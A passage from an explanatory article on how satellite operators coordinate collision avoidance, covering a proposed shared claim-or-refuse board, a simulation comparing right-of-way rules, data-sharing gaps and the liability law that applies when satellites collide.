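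The partners also considered a central authority with a full set of rules. It would have needed confidential details of every fleet, and its rules would have needed constant changes to accommodate private agreements like the one between SpaceX and OneWeb. Countries were building their own traffic centres and were unlikely to accept a single set of rules. The authority also could not have forced anyone to move.

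They settled on a shared board where each operator states its position on a serious conjunction:

| Status | Meaning | What the other operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody has taken responsibility | Claim the conjunction if time is running out |
| Claimed | One operator will move and submit a new path | Keep to its published path |
| Refused | One operator will not move | Claim the conjunction itself |

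An operator may refuse because its satellite has no thrusters, the warning came too late, or the risk is below its own threshold. The refusal is still useful because the other operator then knows it has to act. Under a fixed rule, an operator might wait for the other satellite to move when that satellite's controllers had never seen the warning. On such a board, the Aeolus conjunction would have stayed at "none", and ESA could have claimed it without waiting for an email.

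The board has its own weaknesses. If one operator must commit to a burn 24 hours before an encounter and the other can wait until 12, the one that can wait can leave every manoeuvre to the other. Both can also refuse to move. Hejduk and colleagues would leave this to the authorities that license the satellites, which could check the board's records and act against operators that shirk. That might discourage free riders over time, but it would come too late for a conjunction in which both operators had already refused to move.

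In the planned trial, Starling's satellites would calculate collision probabilities from uploaded warnings and plan their own avoidance burns, much as Starlink's do. People would hold the kill switches and manually handle, outside the new system, any conjunction with a collision probability above the usual action threshold of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. To create test cases, the partners planned to lower the threshold artificially so that harmless encounters would count as dangerous. Even a perfect result would therefore show more about the software and the messages than about how operators behave when a collision is likely.

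The trial was due to start in January 2024, but one of the four satellites, which needed frequent reboots, delayed it by about five months. The new schedule ran from 20 May to the end of December. Newman and Hejduk wrote their paper before the main trial, so it doesn't include results or the number of conjunctions tested. They expected SpaceX to keep the screening service running afterwards and open it to others. According to Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*, SpaceX now offers satellite operators its own screening platform for free.

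### Simulating a right of way

A fixed rule would still be simpler than a claim for every conjunction. Borowitz and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and NASA, tested five such rules by simulating a year of traffic among 5,824 working satellites in low orbit, using data from January 2023. Whenever the probability of collision exceeded 1 in 100,000, the rule being tested determined which satellite would move, 24 hours before the encounter. They left out conjunctions within a single large constellation because its operator can resolve those itself.

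| Who has to move | Total manoeuvres | University | Civil government | Military | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The more massive satellite | 9,747 | 0 | 849 | 306 | 8,592 |
| The less massive satellite | 9,716 | 207 | 1,122 | 364 | 8,023 |
| Military satellites first | 9,534 | 17 | 788 | 576 | 8,153 |
| Commercial satellites first | 10,168 | 10 | 144 | 15 | 9,999 |
| American satellites | 9,805 | 205 | 1,178 | 389 | 8,033 |

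The choice of rule changes the total number of manoeuvres by less than 7 per cent. The true effect may be smaller, because the paper lists only 9,393 conjunctions for the military-first rule, fewer than the manoeuvres attributed to them. The rule matters far more to particular groups. Military satellites move 576 times a year under one rule and 15 times under another. Commercial operators make more than 80 per cent of the manoeuvres under all five rules, but they own 86 per cent of the satellites.

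Borowitz and colleagues favour making the less massive satellite move, because this spreads the work roughly in proportion to the number of satellites and uses less fuel. The fuel for a small burn is approximately:

fuel = *m* × Δ*v* ÷ (*g* × *I*sp)

Here *m* is the satellite's mass, Δ*v* the change in speed, *g* the gravitational acceleration at the Earth's surface and *I*sp the engine's efficiency in seconds. The simulation uses 200 seconds for conventional thrusters and 5,000 for the low-thrust engines common in large constellations. Suppose an old one-tonne satellite with conventional thrusters meets a 260-kilogram Starlink satellite. The old satellite would use about 51 grams of fuel to change its speed by 0.1 metres per second. The Starlink satellite would need to change its speed by about 20 per cent more, because it accelerates slowly, but would use only 0.6 grams.

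Most of that difference comes from the engine, not the mass. A rule that made the satellite with the more efficient engine move might save even more, but other operators would need to know what engine each satellite has. Even for mass and ownership, the researchers found gaps and contradictions in the public databases and had to compile their own list. Two operators who looked up different masses could each conclude that the other had to move, or each conclude that they had to move themselves.

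The simulation also assumes that every satellite can manoeuvre and every operator obeys. Many university satellites have no thrusters, so some of the 207 manoeuvres in the table could not have happened. The model excludes debris and includes only 3,323 Starlink satellites, but SpaceX now operates more than 11,000.

### Why satellites have no TCAS

Airliners avoid manoeuvring into each other because their TCAS computers coordinate to send them in opposite directions. A similar system for satellites would need both satellites to carry compatible equipment, and nothing requires operators to install it. At a congress in October 2026, SpaceX's Michael Nicolls said that no global treaty or standard requires operators to share their satellites' positions and manoeuvres, according to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches*.

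TCAS has to project the other aircraft's path for less than a minute. Satellite operators need to know where the other satellite will be in several hours, which depends on what its operator intends to do. The extra time lets people negotiate, but it also lets them change their plans.

In October 2026, SpaceX reported that Starlink had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites that year. Only about half belonged to operators that share their flight paths, according to UA.News, although WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) gives the figure as half of the operators. Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches, or about 900 a day, within four hours of a manoeuvre that the other operator had not announced.

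SpaceX acknowledged that not all of the approaches were dangerous, but it has not published how many were. Clubic's *Starlink frôle la collision* (2026) describes a dangerous one from August 2026. The warning came 30 minutes before the encounter, too late to use the engines, so the Starlink satellite could only duck. The two passed 134 metres apart.

In Nicolls's figures, the satellites whose operators don't share data were mainly Chinese and Russian, but some American, European and Japanese operators don't share data either. He suggested that some operators see secrecy as a competitive or strategic advantage. He estimated that SpaceX's cameras detect about 90 per cent of the manoeuvring satellites that cross Starlink's orbits, but the cameras can detect a burn only after it has started.

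Shared data can also be wrong. In its July filing, SpaceX complained that some ephemerides showed satellites on course to hit the ground when they were in stable circular orbits, and that others were far less accurate than stated. A file with overstated accuracy could be worse than none, because the other operator's software would treat a guess as a reliable position.

Satellites also have no equivalent of the rule that pilots follow TCAS over a controller's instructions. Dickey (2023) argues that the rules for ships are a better model for space than aviation's, partly because the legal position at sea is more like that in orbit. The comparison works well for the NASA agreement, in which one side gives way and the other holds its course, as two crossing ships do. But a ship's officer can usually see if the other vessel fails to turn, whereas a satellite operator may find out only from the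 next tracking update.

### Who authorises and who pays

No international body authorises a satellite's manoeuvres. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, which they must authorise and continually supervise. In the United States, the FCC does much of this through its licences. A rule it adopted in 2020 requires applicants to certify that they will assess every conjunction warning and reduce the risk if necessary. Appropriate steps include contacting the other operator and sharing ephemerides, but the rule doesn't determine which of two satellites must move. In October 2025, the FCC proposed replacing its satellite licensing rules altogether, so this wording may change.

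Some obligations apply only to SpaceX, which publishes its manoeuvre counts because of commitments it made in licensing proceedings in 2021 and 2022. It has called for other operators to report theirs too, including companies that hold foreign licences but sell services in America.

The US Department of Commerce is building a Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) to give civil and private operators the warnings they now get from the military. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* describes safety notifications and on-demand screening, and gives January 2026 as the planned date for full release. The system only advises, so an operator that receives a warning still decides what to do.

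A licence from one country can increase the number of satellites that every other operator has to avoid. Michelman (2026) reported in December, in *Government Approves SpaceX's Plan to Launch One Million Satellites*, that the US government had approved the plan. Other governments can object, but they have no veto. In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had manoeuvred twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that it had found no significant probability of collision and knew of no Chinese attempt to contact SpaceX or American officials beforehand.

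If two satellites collide, the Liability Convention of 1972 applies between the states that launched them. A launching state must pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault. It must pay for damage to another state's satellite in orbit only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. More than one state can count as a launching state. Russia would qualify for the OneWeb satellites of 2021 because the rocket took off from its territory.

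The Convention does not define fault. Suppose a British operator claims a conjunction and moves its satellite, which then hits an American one that had made an unannounced burn an hour earlier. Britain could argue that a careful operator would have kept the American satellite on its course, and the United States could answer that no binding rule required this. A shared board would give Britain much better evidence by showing which operator had claimed the conjunction and which path the other had published. But if the two governments could not agree, a claims commission's decision would bind them only if they had agreed in advance to be bound. No state is publicly known to have won compensation for a collision in orbit on the basis of fault.

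NASA could not use the Convention against SpaceX, because the treaty does not cover damage that a launching state's satellite does to that state's own nationals or, in practice, to its own agencies. The agreement between NASA and SpaceX creates no claims beyond those in existing law, so a court would have to apply ordinary American law.

Nobody reimburses an operator for moving its satellite to avoid a collision. The Liability Convention covers death, injury and damage to property, and a successful manoeuvre prevents all three. The operator that moves therefore pays for the fuel and any interruption to its service, even if the other satellite caused the conjunction by changing course without notice.
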